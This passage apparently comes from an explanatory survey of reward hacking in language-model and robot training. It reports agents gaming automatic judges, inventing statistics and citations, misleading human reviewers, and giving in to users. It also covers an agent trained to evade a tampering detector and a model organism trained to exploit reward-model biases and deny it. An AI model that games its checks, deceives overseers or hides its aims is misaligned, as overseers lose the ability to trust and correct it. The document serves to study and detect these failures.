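The trained agents invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the reviewer wrote. In one case the trained agent's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and a program from the agent's earlier version passed 58.3%, yet the reviewer's own tests found a fault only in the earlier version's program. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the misses. Agents that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests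 that flaws in the automatic judges caused the problem.

These figures are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and attribute a significant portion of the findings to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. If they are right, the original study may still show that an agent can exploit an automatic judge in ways that get past reviewers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually has this effect.

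Some exploits look ordinary because people rarely check the relevant fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a reader can tell an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced only by looking up the source, and the usual process for collecting preferences leaves out this laborious step. A fresh reader who also skips it will approve the invented citation, as the model did. Tuning the text that precedes an agent's prompt can also raise the agent's scores from LLM judges in a way that standard checks mostly miss.

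### Averages that hide an exploit

An exploit that anyone would recognize can also go unnoticed if nobody looks at the right cases. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. Some attempts opened the upper drawer instead, which a person watching the video would see at once.

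Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the agent succeeds more often after training. Robometer passed both checks. Before the agent's training, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The agent's success rate then rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. But the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training the same agent on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong drawers by only 1.6.

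The 85% was an average over two very different kinds of failure. In about 83% of failures the robot achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above these about 91% of the time. The other 17% opened the wrong drawer, and there it ranked successes higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance:

0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 ≈ 0.85.

Optimization raises both outcomes because of what they compete with. When training maximizes score minus a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

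(starting probability) × e^(score/β).

With a strong penalty, any kind of output becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for attempts on the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, so training favored both over attempts that achieved little.

The same formula applies to the earlier example of the 1,000 employees, where the judge scored a plain report 3, an offer of another flight 6 and a lie 9. With β = 1, offers of another flight rise from 9.9% of replies to 60%, and lies rise from 0.1% to 12%. A developer who tracked only how often customers received a useful offer would see a large improvement and miss the increase in lies.

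Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check that developers can run before training. They collect attempts from the untrained agent, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the reward model's average scores for each group. If wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they can replace, the researchers predict that training will make wrong-object attempts more common. Their predictions were right in all nine studies, and they made seven of them before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, they predicted that stacks with the wrong block would become more common in one arrangement, where such stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in the other two, and wrong-block stacks disappeared there.

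The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person can label the videos by hand. It would expose false booking reports if the developer compared a sample of replies with the reservation system, but it would miss any trick the developer had not thought of. In principle the check also works with a live judge's ratings, but an agent that changes the judge during training would change the scores on which the prediction is based.

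Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward by altering the evidence. After each attempt, they copied the simulated scene, put back every object that the instruction didn't name, and had Robometer score the altered images. In the arrangement where training had spread the error, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. On a real robot arm, agents trained on ordinary Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for agents trained with the repaired scores. Few people would agree to judge thousands of attempts twice, once from the original images and once from the altered ones.

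### Looking inside the judge and the agent

Researchers can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Wen and colleagues tried a method that Anthropic researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears. The method takes the difference between the activations for two short texts, one where an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one where it says it isn't. This difference gives a direction, and the method measures where the activations for later outputs lie along it. On the sleeper agent, the method scored a random bad program as more suspicious than a random good one 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' agent, even an improved version did little better than chance.

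*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets such a result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, so the agent's activations may still contain a usable signal that a detector trained on the right kind of mistake might find. But much of the positive evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions.

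Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared activations from groups of eight replies that exploited a reward model and eight normal ones. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting replies and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two kinds. This suggests that a detector could separate them, but the researchers don't report how many exploits one would catch, and they had to know beforehand which replies were exploits. The activations may also differ only because the texts do. In one case the reward model had learned to favor apologies, which a reader could notice without special tools. The researchers also found that the same reply produced quite different activations at different stages of training, so a detector fitted early may stop working.

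Researchers can also inspect the judge's internal workings. *IR³* (2026) splits a reward model's score among interpretable features, then measures how much each one contributes to exploits. It reports that over 90% of the outputs it flagged were real exploits, though this figure doesn't account for exploits it missed.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one agent to exploit a frozen reward model and a small network, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations. They select examples for the auditor with the score

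S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the agent's reply outscores the reply that people preferred. C measures how similar those two replies are in how they differ from the reply people rejected. S is therefore high when a reply scores very high for something other than what people liked. In later training, a reply gets less reward if the auditor detects a likely exploit.

One test measured how often a model with 8 billion parameters gave up correct answers when a user disagreed.

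| Training | Gave in to the user | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| Reward model hardened with Bukharin and colleagues' attacker | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| Reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

Beigi and colleagues point out that the hardened model keeps any bias that the attacker's two reward models share. Their auditor had better information because they checked its examples of good replies against the task's own measures of quality. In the booking case, a developer would need the reservation records to do the same.

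When a detector's output affects the reward, the agent has a reason to evade the detector, as the agent that pushed blocks past its tampering detector did. Wang and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of monitoring models during training. Beigi and colleagues freeze their auditor during the final training and argue that it has already faced a stronger opponent. A developer can avoid the problem by using a detector only to decide when to stop training, which is one purpose of the diagnostic in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). However, repeatedly choosing the runs that look cleanest would bring back some of the pressure to evade the detector.

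### When the agent hides its aim

An agent that knows its judge's weaknesses may also deny exploiting them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built such an agent at Anthropic from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for unnecessary decimals, film recommendations and the populations of countries. They then rewarded it for exploiting these biases, and finally trained it to deny doing so.

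Before the final round, an automated interviewer got the agent to mention the biases. Afterwards the agent almost never mentioned them, even when the interviewer already knew the secret. Two other techniques, which had the agent continue a text as the user or as an outside commentator, also stopped working.

The researchers then searched the model's activations with a tool that hadn't been adapted to that model. One feature was active where the agent exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding decimals. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped someone who didn't know what to look for.

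The exploits were easy to see. In one sample conversation, the interviewer asked why an answer about photosynthesis restated a percentage as odds and ended with documentary recommendations. The agent's denials hid its reason for writing this way, but a developer can penalize pointless odds without knowing the reason. Exploits based on a weakness that people share would leave no such oddity. Sheshadri and colleagues also deliberately gave the agent its aim, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces it.

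### Predicting an exploit before training

Before starting a full training run, developers can sometimes estimate how soon an exploit will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs are exploits. They collected 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems that had faulty tests. In some runs, the model could replace the real tests with its own. In others, it could write code that gave the right output only for the examples in the prompt.

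Their simulator doesn't contain a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the agent solves it, exploits the tests or does something else. It draws outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities as training would, including how rewarding an exploit on one problem affects the others. The researchers fitted these adjustments to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the results of eight new training setups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted onset was typically off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each new setup were off by 23.5%.

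How soon exploits took over depended not only on how often the model exploited the tests before training, but also on the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Exploits took over sooner when easy problems came first, an ordering many developers use to speed up learning. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions become rare when the hard problems arrive, so exploits have less competition. They used the simulator to choose four other orderings, and in real training exploits took over 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

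Scoring a simulated run this way requires reliably recognizing exploits, which these researchers could do because they knew the loopholes. Their judges were also test programs and did not imitate people. If a detector counted every convincing false booking report as a successful booking, the simulator would learn to predict a rise in success.

### Who notices after release

Training on real customers provides a delayed check against the facts, because the people it harms can complain. A customer who believes a false booking report will learn the truth at the airport, if not before, and will probably tell the company. Training on simulated customers harms nobody, but they never discover the truth, so their mistakes may stay hidden until release. They also tend to be more patient than real customers, so even a visibly clumsy assistant may get few bad ratings in training.

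Complaints don't help when the agent has changed what the customer wants, because someone who has lost interest in New York has nothing to report. Complaints are also a poor guide to exploits that affect few people. So are public benchmarks, which missed the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' study. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none that involves a vulnerable user. With a simulation, the developer can generate a thousand conversations with vulnerable users, but must first decide what makes a user vulnerable.

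No published experiment seems to have trained the same agent once on people's verdicts and once on a model of those people, then compared how often reviewers caught the exploits. Wen and colleagues trained only against automatic judges, and so did Liang and colleagues in their shopping experiment. A fair comparison would need the same starting agent and similar amounts of optimization in both arms, with reviewers who didn't know which agent they were checking. It would also need a task with known answers, so the researchers could count the exploits both the judge and the reviewers missed. Reading questions would work, and accepting a wrong answer would do volunteers little harm.
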